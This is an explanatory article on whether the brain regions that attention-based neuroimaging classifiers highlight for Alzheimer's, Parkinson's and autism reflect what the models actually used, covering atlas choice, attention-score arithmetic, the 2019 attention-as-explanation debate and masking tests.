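# Checking the brain regions an attention-based neuroimaging classifier relies on against known disease anatomy

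## What is being compared: scans, classifiers and known disease anatomy

A neuroimaging classifier is a computer program that takes a brain scan and returns a diagnostic label, such as "Alzheimer's disease" or "cognitively normal". Most recent classifiers are deep learning models, which pass the scan through many layers of simple calculations with millions of adjustable numbers. During training, software adjusts those numbers until the labels match doctors' diagnoses for a large set of example scans. Nobody writes down rules for telling a diseased brain from a healthy one, and it is hard to work out such rules from the finished model.

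That opacity is a problem in medicine because a model can learn accidental associations in its training scans and then fail on new patients (Rahman, Calhoun and Plis, 2026, *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*). Researchers therefore often publish, alongside the label, a map or ranked list of the brain regions that counted most. They compare these regions with what is already known about the disease and commonly offer agreement as a reason to trust the model.

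The comparison is usually informal. Munroe, da Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, reviewed 75 studies that explained their models in some way. Researchers did not check the explanations against biology in 26 of these studies, and checked them only qualitatively in 31, often by noting that earlier papers had reported the same regions. In the remaining 18, they measured how well the explanations agreed with biology.

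### One case in detail

Slimi, Cherif and colleagues trained a model to sort MRI slices into three groups: Alzheimer's disease, mild cognitive impairment (measurable decline that does not yet much disturb daily life) and cognitively normal (*Biologically inspired hybrid model for Alzheimer’s disease classification using structural MRI*, 2025). They reported 99.58% accuracy and listed the top three regions for each group "by average attention weight". For Alzheimer's disease these were the hippocampus, the lateral ventricles and the entorhinal cortex. The hippocampus is a small structure deep in each temporal lobe that is needed to form new memories, and the entorhinal cortex lies next to it. The lateral ventricles are fluid-filled chambers that widen as the tissue around them shrinks. A neurologist would expect all three regions, and the researchers concluded that their maps "confirm that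 the model's decisions are biologically plausible".

The details of the study make that conclusion less secure. The lateral ventricles also appear in the list for healthy people, with the comment that their size is normal, so the same region counts as a sign of disease in one group and of health in another. The maps are not strictly attention weights, because the researchers computed them from gradients (measures of how strongly the output responds to small changes) in the image-filtering part of the model. That part reached only 75.67% accuracy on its own. The other part raised the accuracy further, but the maps reflect it at best indirectly. The researchers concede in their limitations section that the model "does not explicitly highlight which spatiotemporal features" drive its decisions.

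Other papers have drawn similar conclusions from similar maps. *Not Only Grey Matter* (2025) reports peaks at the hippocampus, the neighbouring parahippocampal gyrus and the thalamus, and says this overlap "confirms the network's diagnostic fidelity". *Alzheimer's disease detection from structural brain MRI using FFA U-Net segmentation* holds that attention on the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex increases clinical confidence in the predictions. *PredatorNet* (Deenadayalan and Shantharajah, 2026) goes further and builds overlap with the hippocampus into a numerical "Clinical Trust Score". *Small-Data Deep Learning for Alzheimer-Spectrum Classification from Structural MRI* is more cautious. Its maps centred on the area around the ventricles, which fits Alzheimer's disease well enough, but it warns that such maps indicate where the model focuses and are not direct evidence of pathology.

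### Three conditions and three kinds of scan

Alzheimer's disease, the leading cause of dementia, is a slow loss of brain tissue that usually damages memory first. The loss is accompanied by abnormal deposits of the proteins amyloid and tau. Parkinson's disease is a progressive movement disorder that causes tremor, stiffness and slowness. It follows the death of dopamine-producing cells in the brainstem and leads to dementia in some patients. Autism is a developmental condition, present from early childhood, that affects social communication and involves repetitive behaviour or narrow interests. Clinicians diagnose it from behaviour.

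Most of the data come from three kinds of scan. Structural magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) shows tissue in detail, and software can use the images to measure the volume of a structure or the thickness of the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It can show atrophy, the loss of brain tissue. FDG-PET (positron emission tomography with a radioactive form of glucose) measures how much glucose each part of the brain takes up, and low uptake indicates hypometabolism, or reduced glucose use. Resting-state functional MRI tracks slow changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of nerve-cell activity, while the person lies in the scanner without a task. Two regions whose signals rise and fall together have high functional connectivity, a statistical relation that does not require a direct nerve tract between them.

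The kind of scan determines which findings a classifier can fairly be checked against. A region can have altered connectivity without visible shrinkage, so a study of atrophy cannot refute a connectivity result. Findings also depend on the stage of illness. *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer's Disease* (Menezes, Barbosa and Rodrigues, 2026) places early atrophy about 15 to 17 years before symptoms and detectable hypometabolism about 10 years before. The reference map, meaning the set of regions that independent studies have found altered in the disease, should therefore suit both the scan type and the stage of illness. Researchers should choose this map before they examine the model, since otherwise they can pick supporting papers to fit the result.

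### Where the scans come from

Most studies draw on a few public collections. The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI) began in 2003 and gathers scans, cognitive tests and other measurements from research centres across the United States and Canada. *Investigating the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Neuroimaging‐Based Dementia Diagnosis* (Martin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes its standardised scanning protocols, regular follow-up visits and diagnoses by expert consensus. The Parkinson's Progression Markers Initiative (PPMI) follows people with Parkinson's disease and healthy volunteers over years. The Autism Brain Imaging Data Exchange (ABIDE) pools scans of autistic and non-autistic people from many laboratories.

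Laboratories reuse public scan collections because building their own would require hundreds of diagnosed volunteers, scanner time for each and, for a disease that develops slowly, years of follow-up. The public collections include diagnoses with the scans, and using the same data makes it easier to compare the accuracy of different models.

Alzheimer's studies depend heavily on ADNI, though. Munroe and colleagues list 13 that used hybrid or generative models, two families of model with explanations built in, and all 13 used ADNI. Of the 278 Alzheimer's studies that Menezes and colleagues reviewed, only about 4% tested a model on a truly independent group of patients. This affects the anatomical check too. If a model trained on ADNI highlights a region, and the paper cited in support also used ADNI data, part of the agreement comes from analysing the same people twice.

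### From a scan to a list of regions

A structural scan of the brain contains well over a million points. To identify the hippocampus in hundreds of people, researchers need an atlas, a standard map that assigns each point of the brain to a named region of interest, or region for short. Software first shifts, rotates and stretches each scan to fit a common template, so that the same atlas can be applied to every scan.

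*Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (Tewari, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes atlases that differ in coverage and number of regions. The Automated Anatomical Labeling (AAL) atlas has 90 regions, or 116 with the cerebellum. The Desikan-Killiany atlas divides only the cortex, into 68 regions. The Schaefer atlas, which groups points by their functional MRI signals, comes in versions with 100 to 1,000 regions.

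An atlas lets researchers turn a scan into a vector, a list with one number per region, such as its volume or average glucose uptake. The 90-region AAL atlas reduces the scan's million points to 90 numbers. Researchers more often turn a functional scan into a network, in which each region is a node and the link between two nodes is usually the Pearson correlation of their signals (their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations, which ranges from −1 to 1). Ninety regions yield 4,005 pairs, and 1,000 regions yield 499,500. Other models, including the one Slimi and colleagues built, take the image itself, and researchers name the highlighted areas afterwards.

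The choice of atlas limits what the check can find. The hippocampus is not among the 68 Desikan-Killiany regions, so a model that receives only values for those regions can never rank it first, however much the disease has damaged it. Even when an atlas covers the whole brain, its boundaries affect which regions rank highest. *Integrating multi-atlas neuroimaging data for robust biomarker identification in neuropsychiatric disorders* lists the ten regions with the highest average attention weight on ABIDE scans under each of three atlases. The right thalamus made the list under AAL but not under a 246-region atlas, where parts of the amygdala and insula did.

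Many current models divide the scan into pieces, either square patches of the image or atlas regions, and hold a numerical description of each piece. They update each description by mixing in information from the others, and an attention weight sets how much one piece contributes to the updated description of another. The model computes these weights separately for each scan. Researchers average or otherwise combine them into a region importance score, a single number per region. A high weight on the hippocampus means that information from it went into the descriptions of other pieces, but the weight doesn't show what that information was or whether the final label depended on it. Rahman and colleagues caution that explanations built into a model still need checking after training, just as other explanations do.

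### Plausibility and faithfulness

An explanation's plausibility is easy to confuse with its faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language processing, defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning. In brain imaging, those people are mostly clinicians, and agreement with known anatomy convinces them. So plausibility here means how well an explanation agrees with what experts already believe about the disease, and faithfulness means how well it reflects what the model used.

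An anatomist can judge plausibility from the list of regions alone. Judging faithfulness requires experiments on the model, such as masking a highlighted region and measuring how much the output changes, and even these give only indirect evidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats validating faithfulness as an open problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. The convenience of judging plausibility probably explains some of its popularity. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) describes the same imbalance in research on language models, where most evaluations of models' self-explanations concern plausibility.

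A disease changes a scan in several ways, so knowing the disease does not show which of those changes a particular model used. *AdaptAD* (2026) compared seven image-based methods on the same participants. The evidence its own model used lay mainly in the lateral ventricles, the white matter around them and the inferior temporal region, while the evidence used by another model, MedicalNet, lay directly on the hippocampus. Both patterns fit Alzheimer's disease, so known anatomy could not show which map came from which model.

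Crossing the two properties gives four cases.

| | Agrees with known anatomy | Does not agree |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | The model used regions that the disease is known to affect | The model used something outside the reference map |
| **Unfaithful** | The list looks right, but the model used something else | The list is a poor guide to the model and does not fit the disease |

A researcher can find which column an explanation belongs in by comparing it with published anatomy, but this comparison does not identify the row. The row affects what a clinician or developer should do.

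When an explanation is faithful and agrees with known anatomy, a clinician can check whether the highlighted tissue is abnormal, and a developer can stop worrying that the model ignores the brain. The label may still be wrong. *Parcel2Progression* (2026) traced a false-positive Alzheimer's prediction to a consistent pattern of evidence in the medial temporal lobe (the area around the hippocampus) and in deeper structures. The model relied on the expected anatomy, but a hippocampus can also shrink for other reasons, including ordinary ageing.

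An explanation that agrees with known anatomy but is unfaithful does the most harm. The clinician gains confidence for a reason unrelated to the prediction, and the developer stops looking for a fault that may be there, such as reliance on a shortcut (a feature that predicts the label in the dataset without reflecting the disease). *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) warns that such explanations may deceive users about a model's behavior, and *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* suggests that they "may be the worst-case scenario" where an explanation has legal consequences. Munroe and colleagues note that some popular explanation methods still produce convincing maps after researchers have replaced the model's learned numbers with random ones.

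A faithful explanation that departs from known anatomy is the most useful kind to the developer. The model may have learned a shortcut, the reference map may be incomplete, or the disease may have an undescribed effect. Until someone finds out which, clinicians have good reason to be cautious about the prediction. Researchers tend to interpret such departures as discoveries. In *Not Only Grey Matter*, which also used gene activity as an input, eight of the ten most influential genes had known links to processes involved in Alzheimer's disease, and the researchers proposed the other two as potential new biomarkers that need further study. They may be right, but if researchers treat matches as confirmation and mismatches as discoveries, no list of genes or regions could count as evidence against the model.

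In the last case, an explanation that is unfaithful and also fails to match known anatomy reveals little about the model, which may be working well. A developer should repair or replace the explanation method before changing the classifier, and a clinician should ignore the map and ask how the model performs on outside patients. Martin and colleagues probably found an example when they applied eleven explanation methods to their dementia models. Most of the highlighted area fell inside the brain, but the average map from one method, Grad-CAM, extended outside it. They attributed this either to enlarging a coarse map to the size of the scan or to the layer they had computed it from.

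## How attention weights become a ranking of regions

Researchers make several choices when they reduce an attention-based model's attention weights to importance scores for brain regions. The model does not output a ranking itself, so two teams that make different choices can publish different rankings from the same model.

### The attention formula

Many recent classifiers of brain scans are transformers, networks whose central operation is attention. In *ASDFormer*, Izadi and Safayani (2025) trained a transformer to distinguish autistic from non-autistic people using resting-state functional MRI. They divided the brain into 200 regions and represented each region as a vector of its correlations with all 200.

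An attention layer multiplies the vector of each region i by three matrices of learned numbers. This gives three new vectors: the query qᵢ, the key kᵢ and the value vᵢ. The attention weight of region j for region i is

Aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d),

where the sum runs over all N regions. The product qᵢ · kⱼ is large when the query and the key point in similar directions. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key, keeps the products from growing with the size of the vectors. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division turns the terms into shares of a whole. This combination of exponential and division is the softmax function. The layer then builds the new description of region i by adding up the value vectors of all regions in those proportions:

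zᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ.

The weights form a table with N rows and N columns. Row i shows how much each region contributes to the new description of region i, and column j shows how much region j contributes to each of the new descriptions. Unlike a correlation matrix, this table is usually not symmetric. For example, the hippocampus may contribute heavily to the description of the thalamus while the thalamus contributes little to that of the hippocampus.

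### From a table of weights to one score per region

Most models stack several attention layers, so researchers first have to pick one. In the first layer, the vector at position j is still region j's own input, so its weight is clearly linked to that region. Later layers work on vectors that earlier layers have already mixed, so a high weight at position j may credit region j with information from other regions. But the last layer is closest to the diagnosis.

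Each layer also runs several attention calculations in parallel, called heads, each with its own matrices. Izadi and Safayani used eight. Researchers usually average the heads' weights, which treats the heads as equally important. However, the model multiplies their combined output by another learned matrix, which may give some heads almost no influence. Taking the highest weight across heads instead would favour a region that only one head weights heavily.

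Averaging the individual tables into one group table hides differences between people. If each of 90 patients had very high weights on a different one of 90 regions, the average would be flat. When the average includes both patients and healthy volunteers, a region that gets a lot of attention in everyone will rank near the top, even if it doesn't help tell the groups apart.

That leaves an N-by-N table, and the last step is to average it in one direction. Here is a made-up table for three regions.

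| | Hippocampus | Thalamus | Motor cortex | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hippocampus** | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.333 |
| **Thalamus** | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.333 |
| **Motor cortex** | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.333 |
| **Column mean** | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | |

The softmax makes every row sum to 1. The mean of a row is therefore always 1/N, whatever the model has learned, and it cannot rank anything. The column means do differ. They measure attention received, the average share that a region contributes to the descriptions of all regions. With plain averaging at every step, the region importance score of region j is

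scoreⱼ = (1 / SHN) Σₛ Σₕ Σᵢ Aᵢⱼ,

where S is the number of people, H the number of heads, and the table A differs for each person s and head h. These scores always add up to 1. If attention were perfectly even, each would equal 1/N, so multiplying a score by N gives its size relative to an even share.

An individual row is still useful for showing which regions contribute to the description of one region. Izadi and Safayani read rows this way after selecting their regions by another method.

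### A worked example

*HOI-Brain* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports the scores of all 90 regions for each of the three diseases, so readers can check the arithmetic. The model converts each functional scan into three kinds of table, which describe pairs of regions, groups of four regions whose signals rise or fall together, and hollow patterns that such groups leave in the network. Each kind of table passes through its own attention layers.

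To get region scores, they took the first-layer attention table for each of the three kinds of input, weighted each table by how much the model relied on that kind of input for a given person, and added the three together. They averaged the result over everyone in the dataset, then took what they call the "row-wise mean". They do not say how they combined the attention heads.

The published scores are probably column means, which measure the attention each region receives. Averaging along each row, as the description literally says, would give every region 1/90, or 0.0111, even after weighting, because the weights on the three tables also sum to 1. The published scores vary, running from 0.0130 down to 0.0100 on the Parkinson's list. The 90 scores on each list add up to 1, apart from rounding, as column means would. However, the tables describe the scores as "normalized", so rescaling some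 other quantity could also have produced that total.

The scores are close together. In this table, the figures in brackets are multiples of an even share.

| List | 1st region | 10th | 11th | 90th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease (ADNI) | 0.0153 (1.38) | 0.0131 (1.18) | 0.0130 (1.17) | 0.0090 (0.81) |
| Parkinson's disease (PPMI) | 0.0130 (1.17) | 0.0119 (1.07) | 0.0118 (1.06) | 0.0100 (0.90) |
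| Autism (ABIDE) | 0.0133 (1.20) | 0.0117 (1.05) | 0.0117 (1.05) | 0.0102 (0.92) |

On the Parkinson's list, the region in 62nd place scores 0.0108, which is 97% of what it would score if attention were spread evenly across all regions. The top ten regions together hold about 12.2% of the attention, compared with 11.1% under an even spread. Scores fall more steeply on the Alzheimer's list, but its top ten regions still hold only 13.7%.

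Such a list can support a modest claim, for example that the top Parkinson's region received on average 17% more than an even share of attention. It gives little support to the usual practice of naming ten "important" regions and discussing each one. The scores of the tenth and eleventh Parkinson's regions differ by 0.0001. On the autism list, the regions in places 9 to 13 all have the same printed score, but only two of the five are in the published top ten.

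The lists also include no measure of spread in the scores. One of the 90 regions has to rank first, even if the scores differ only by chance variation in training. To show that a region's rank is stable, researchers would need to retrain the model several times, with different random starting values and different subsets of people, and report how much each score varies. Without that, the bottom of the list is as uncertain as the top. A region at 0.93 of an even share still contributes almost as much as the average region, so its low rank does not show that the model did not use it.

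The model behind the Parkinson's list learned to distinguish people with the disease from people at the prodromal stage, who have early signs or risk markers but no diagnosis yet. The data came from 53 people in each group, and the comparison included no healthy volunteers. A region that changes early and then stays the same would be of little use for this task, so a reference map of differences between patients and healthy people is a poor match for the list.

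### Other ways to score regions

Some models combine information from the regions in a single place, which gives a more direct score than averaging over columns. Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches, usually add an extra vector called the class token, which does not represent any patch. The final classifier reads only this vector, so the class token's row in the last attention layer shows how much each patch contributed to the vector used for the diagnosis. The entries in this row, unlike row means, can rank the patches.

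By the last layer, though, each patch's description already contains information from other patches. Attention rollout, a technique that researchers first developed for language models, tries to trace the information back to the original patches. It averages the heads in each layer and then mixes the result with the identity matrix I, usually half and half:

Â = ½A + ½I.

The identity matrix represents the part of each description that a layer passes on unchanged. Rollout then multiplies the Â tables of all layers together, with the last layer on the left. For example, ignoring the identity part, if 0.6 of the class token's new description comes from patch 1, and 0.5 of patch 1's description came from patch 2 one layer earlier, then patch 2 contributes 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 along that path. Rollout adds up the contributions from all such paths. Each row of the product still sums to 1. The half-and-half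 mix is a convention, and the calculation leaves out the other operations between attention layers, so the result only approximates how information moved.

Izadi and Safayani tested how much a class token lowers accuracy by changing only the part of their autism model that turns region descriptions into a diagnosis. They measured AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen autistic person higher than a randomly chosen non-autistic one. The class-token version reached an AUC of 69.84%. A version that sorts regions into clusters before classifying reached 78.91%, but they point out that nobody can trace its decision directly to particular regions. HOI-Brain has the same type of clustering step between its attention layers and its diagnosis.

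Their own design uses pooling, which compresses the descriptions of many regions into one. Graph neural networks, which update each region from its neighbours in the brain network, often pool by selection. A learned function scores each region, and the model keeps only those with the highest scores. These scores can then be used to rank the regions.

ASDFormer has two such pooling modules, which Izadi and Safayani call experts. The first expert keeps eight of the 200 regions and the second keeps four. Each expert assigns its chosen regions weights that sum to 1 and makes its own prediction. A softmax gate sets how much each prediction counts for each person. A region's score is the expert's weight for that region multiplied by the expert's gate value.

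For one correctly classified autistic participant, the gate values were 0.131 for the first expert and 0.869 for the second. The four regions the second expert selected therefore had an average score of 0.869 / 4 = 0.217, and the eight the first expert selected averaged 0.131 / 8 = 0.016. At least 188 of the 200 regions scored exactly zero.

This ranking is much steeper than the one from HOI-Brain, mostly because of the model's design. Izadi and Safayani chose eight and four by experiment, and with those settings a scan can have at most twelve nonzero scores. A steep ranking from such a model is therefore no stronger evidence about the disease than a flat one from a model that spreads its weights. The rankings also describe individuals, and Izadi and Safayani showed them for three autistic participants picked at random from those the model had classified correctly. All four regions selected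 for the third participant belonged to the sensorimotor network, while the selections for the other two also included regions from other networks.

Averaging over everyone can give a high rank to regions that do not separate the groups. *Contrastive Graph Pooling for Explainable Classification of Brain Networks* (Xu, Bian and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem with a model that applies attention twice. One set of weights picks out the most representative regions within each group, and the other gives more weight to the people most typical of their group. The model combines each group's scans into a summary network, contrasts the summaries, and uses the resulting contrast network to guide how it processes each scan.

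Suppose region A scores 0.013 in both patients and healthy volunteers, while region B scores 0.012 in patients and 0.009 in volunteers. Averaging over everyone ranks A first, although only B differs between the groups. A contrast between patients and volunteers ranks B first. The contrast depends on the diagnostic labels in the training data, so any other difference between the groups, such as age or scanner, can affect it too.

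### Rankings that do not come from attention

The "important regions" in a paper about a transformer may not come from its attention weights. In *Information Bottleneck-Guided Adaptive Hypergraph Transformer for Brain Disease Diagnosis*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a model with four attention heads per layer, but they chose their ten most important regions by the smallest p-values in a t-test, which measures how clearly two group averages differ relative to the variation within the groups. A region can do well on this test and receive little attention, or the reverse.

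Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BrainNet Studio*, show how wide the variation is. Their software gathers 27 methods for analysing brain networks and gives each one a ranking of regions in the same format. The numbers behind the rankings have little in common:

- For one dynamic graph model, STAGIN, the software uses attention weights on regions.
- For BrainGNN, a graph network that selects regions, it combines the selection scores with connectivity values.
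- For CD-DSTCN, it uses the overall size of each region's final description.
- For ADRNet, it masks regions and measures how sensitive the model is to their loss.
- For its generic transformer, it relies mainly on functional connectivity, with support from the model's internal representations.

Two rankings from this software may look alike even if one mostly reflects the model's weights and the other mostly reflects the input connectivity data.

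The word "attention" causes a similar confusion in work on brain images. Papers often use "attention map" for a heatmap from Grad-CAM or a related method, as Slimi and colleagues did. Grad-CAM works on convolutional layers, which slide small filters over an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a coarse grid showing where its pattern occurs. Grad-CAM calculates how strongly the output for a chosen diagnosis responds to each feature map, adds up the maps, weighted by those responses, and sets negative values in the total to zero.

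Grad-CAM produces an attribution map, which scores locations by their influence on the output. Its values do not sum to 1, so they cannot be compared with an even share of 1/N. The map also changes with the diagnosis the researcher asks about, whereas a scan's attention weights stay the same. A reader who mistakes a Grad-CAM heatmap for attention weights may therefore misjudge what the numbers mean and which tests apply.

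### Region size and atlas coverage

Researchers should make two further decisions that affect the ranking before they compare it with anatomy. The first is how to combine the scores within each region, since an image model produces a score for each point or patch of the scan. The choice matters because regions differ in size. Suppose a large region has 20,000 points with an average score of 0.2, and a small one has 4,000 points with an average of 0.6. The totals are 4,000 and 2,400, so adding the scores ranks the large region first, while averaging them ranks the small one first.

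A simple correction divides a region's share of the total score by its share of the brain's volume. A result above 1 means the region scored more than its size alone would predict. Averages over few points vary more, so small regions tend to land at the top or bottom of the corrected ranking. Coarse maps also make small regions harder to rank. In a scan with points one millimetre apart, a patch 16 points wide on each side covers about four cubic centimetres, roughly the volume of one hippocampus. Unless the patch lines up with the hippocampus, its score also covers neighbouring tissue.

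In models that start from regions, such as HOI-Brain, each region has one row and one column whatever its size. Large regions may still have cleaner correlations, because Zhao and colleagues averaged the signal over all points in a region, and averaging over more points cancels more noise.

How finely an atlas divides a structure also matters. The AAL atlas splits the inferior frontal gyrus, a fold on the side of the frontal lobe, into three parts on each side, but keeps each hippocampus whole. All three parts of the right inferior frontal gyrus appear among HOI-Brain's top ten regions for Parkinson's disease. Counting them as three findings instead of one changes how well the list seems to agree with the literature, so researchers need to set a rule in advance for merging such parts.

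Scores from atlases with different numbers of regions also need rescaling before they can be compared. A score of 0.0130 is 1.17 times an even share in a 90-region atlas but 2.6 times an even share in a 200-region atlas.

The other decision is which atlas to use. The Desikan-Killiany atlas leaves out the hippocampus, and HOI-Brain's 90 regions leave out the substantia nigra, the brainstem structure most closely linked to Parkinson's disease. The absence of the substantia nigra from the ranking therefore does not show how the model would have used its signal.

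Accuracy is a poor indicator of whether an atlas leaves out important regions. Zhao and colleagues' autism model reached 65.6% accuracy with the AAL atlas and 64.9% with the 100-region Schaefer atlas, which covers only the cortex. Both caudate nuclei were among the top ten regions in the AAL ranking, but they could not appear in the Schaefer ranking because they lie deep in the brain, outside the cortex.

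Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Brain Graph Foundation Model*, trained a model on a large mixed collection of scans and then adapted it to classify autism. The choice of atlas in the first stage had a similarly small effect, with the 100-region Schaefer atlas giving results about one percentage point better than the 116-region AAL atlas. Such a small gain is a weak reason to choose an atlas that omits part of the reference map.

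Before training, researchers can mark every region in the reference map that has no counterpart in the atlas. Those regions cannot be tested, and counting them as missing would treat the researchers' choice of atlas as an error by the model.

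## Whether the ranking shows what the model used

If a model relied on the hippocampus, different hippocampal data would have changed its diagnosis or made it less confident. An attention weight describes only one step inside the model. Several calculations follow before the model reaches a diagnosis, and any of them can make a region's effect larger or smaller than its weight suggests.

### Why a high weight can have little effect

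Region j contributes Aᵢⱼvⱼ to the new description of region i, so its effect depends on its value vector vⱼ as well as its weight Aᵢⱼ. Suppose the thalamus has a weight of 0.6 and the value vector (0.1, 0), while the hippocampus has a weight of 0.2 and the value vector (0, 2). Their contributions are (0.06, 0) and (0, 0.4). The thalamus ranks first by weight, but the hippocampus's contribution is almost seven times as large. The hippocampus still may not affect the diagnosis, because a later layer can discard the second entry.

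Transformer layers also have a skip connection, which adds a region's old description xᵢ to the new mixture:

output = xᵢ + Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ.

If xᵢ is much larger than the sum, the weights have little effect. Attention rollout always mixes the two half and half, but the actual proportion varies between layers and scans.

Different weights can also give exactly the same result. If the weight of each region j in an attention head shifts by δⱼ, the mixture of value vectors vⱼ does not change as long as Σⱼ δⱼ = 0 and Σⱼ δⱼvⱼ = 0. With N regions and d entries in each value vector, these are d + 1 equations in N unknowns, so for 90 regions and 16 entries there are at least 73 independent ways to shift the weights without affecting any later computation. In the simplest case, two regions have the same value vector and weight can move freely between them. Brain data probably often come close to this case,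 because the left and right halves of a structure tend to have similar signals.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of explanation methods, also concludes from experiments on trained models that different attention weights can produce the same output. Those experiments began with a dispute among language researchers in 2019.

### The dispute of 2019

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained models to classify texts and answer questions about them. Most were recurrent networks, which read a text word by word in both directions, with a single attention layer on top. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the attention weights explained the predictions, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

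They ranked the words by the gradient of the output and by how much the output changed when they removed each word. They then compared each ranking with the attention weights using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orderings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Attention agreed with the gradients at 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on a set of newsgroup posts. Agreement rose to about 0.65 on both datasets when they replaced the recurrent network with a simpler one that processed each word on its own. This matters for brain models because a transformer mixes information between regions in every layer, which makes it more like the recurrent network than the simple one.

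Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights while keeping the rest of the model fixed. In one negative review, the model put most weight on the word "waste". They found a second set of weights that favoured "was" and gave the same output, 0.01. Randomly shuffling that review's weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the results on agreement but objected to the second experiment. A trained model computes its weights from parameters learned together with the rest of the model, but Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights independently of those parameters and separately for each text. The average film review in the data has 179 words, so they could adjust 179 weights to match one output number. Finding such weights does not show that any trained model would attend to "was". Wiegreffe and Pinter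 also argued that a set of weights can be one valid explanation without being the only one.

They proposed four tests:

- **Fixed, equal weights.** They retrained the model with attention held even. On a news dataset the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, went from 0.964 to 0.960. On hospital records of diabetes it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They dropped the news datasets, since "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".
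- **Other random seeds.** They trained eight copies from different starting values to see how much the weights vary without any interference.
- **Transfer to a simpler model.** They gave the trained weights to a model that sees each word in isolation. On the diabetes records it scored 0.753 with these weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.404 with equal weights.
- **A trained adversary.** They trained a whole model to make the same predictions with different attention. Its weights differed less from the originals than those Jain and Wallace had found. When Wiegreffe and Pinter passed them to the simpler model, it scored only 0.503 on diabetes, although on anaemia records it did as well as with the original weights (0.932 against 0.931).

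The reply showed that attention weights can indicate which inputs matter, at least in some models and on some data. It did not justify the usual practice of publishing a ranking without testing it. Both papers studied text models with one attention layer, so neither result applies directly to a transformer that classifies brain scans.

### What later work on transformers added

Later researchers found a similar gap in transformers when they removed whole attention heads. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recounts experiments in which the heads with the highest average attention weights were not the most important ones for the task. Heads that gave high weight to neighbouring words were among the least important. The paper concludes that establishing cause requires intervening on the model, not just looking at its attention weights.

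*Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) argues that researchers cannot meaningfully alter attention weights in isolation because, as Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued, the model learned them jointly with its other parameters. The paper's proposed methods combine attention with established ways of dividing the output among the inputs. Masking the input is a more useful test than editing the attention weights because it leaves the model intact.

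*In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) compares attention rollout with attention flow, which treats the attention tables as a network of pipes with limited capacity. Rollout generally gives sharper and more localised maps, while flow spreads importance more widely. When the two methods rank regions differently, at most one ranking can be right for a given model, and the attention weights do not show which.

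*There is More to Attention* (2025) still supports using attention maps, provided they are filtered statistically before being combined across layers. It reports that the filtered maps are both faithful and plausible to people, but its evidence comes from ordinary image models. For functional MRI, the review *Transformers for fMRI analysis* advises against reading attention maps as showing mechanisms of disease.

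### Masking regions

The most direct test of a ranking is to hide the top regions and see what happens. *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) gives a typical procedure. The researchers scored each input feature with attention rollout and two other methods, set the top K% of features to zero, with K running from 5 to 30, and calculated the drop in performance:

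ΔM(K) = M(unmasked) − M(masked at K).

They took large drops in performance as confirmation that the ranking had found causally important features. But a drop needs a baseline, because hiding a third of any input is likely to hurt performance somewhat. For brain regions, the natural baseline is to hide the same number of randomly chosen regions, many times, and check whether hiding the top-ranked ones hurts performance more.

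The replacement value is harder to choose. A zero in a list of correlations means "unrelated", and a zero in a list of volumes means the structure is absent. The training data may contain neither, so the model's output may change because the input is unusual.

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) measured how much this choice matters for a vision transformer that classified breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. For each explanation method, they hid patches of the scan in order of importance, 5% at a time, and tracked the model's confidence. A faithful ranking makes confidence fall early, which leaves a small area under the confidence curve. They repeated the test with black patches, white patches, patches filled with the image's lowest intensity, and attention masking, which removes a patch from the model's calculations. Lower numbers are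 better in this table.

| Order of hiding | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Gradient Attention Rollout, which combines attention with gradients, narrowly beats Grad-CAM with black patches, loses to it with white ones and ties with it under attention masking. The two differ by at most 0.010 and their confidence intervals overlap, so the change in ranking is weak evidence by itself. The comparison with random order is stronger evidence. With black patches, even the best method is barely distinguishable from chance, and HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, does slightly worse than chance. Under attention masking, all three are clearly better than chance, so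 a researcher who tested only with black patches could have dismissed a useful map.

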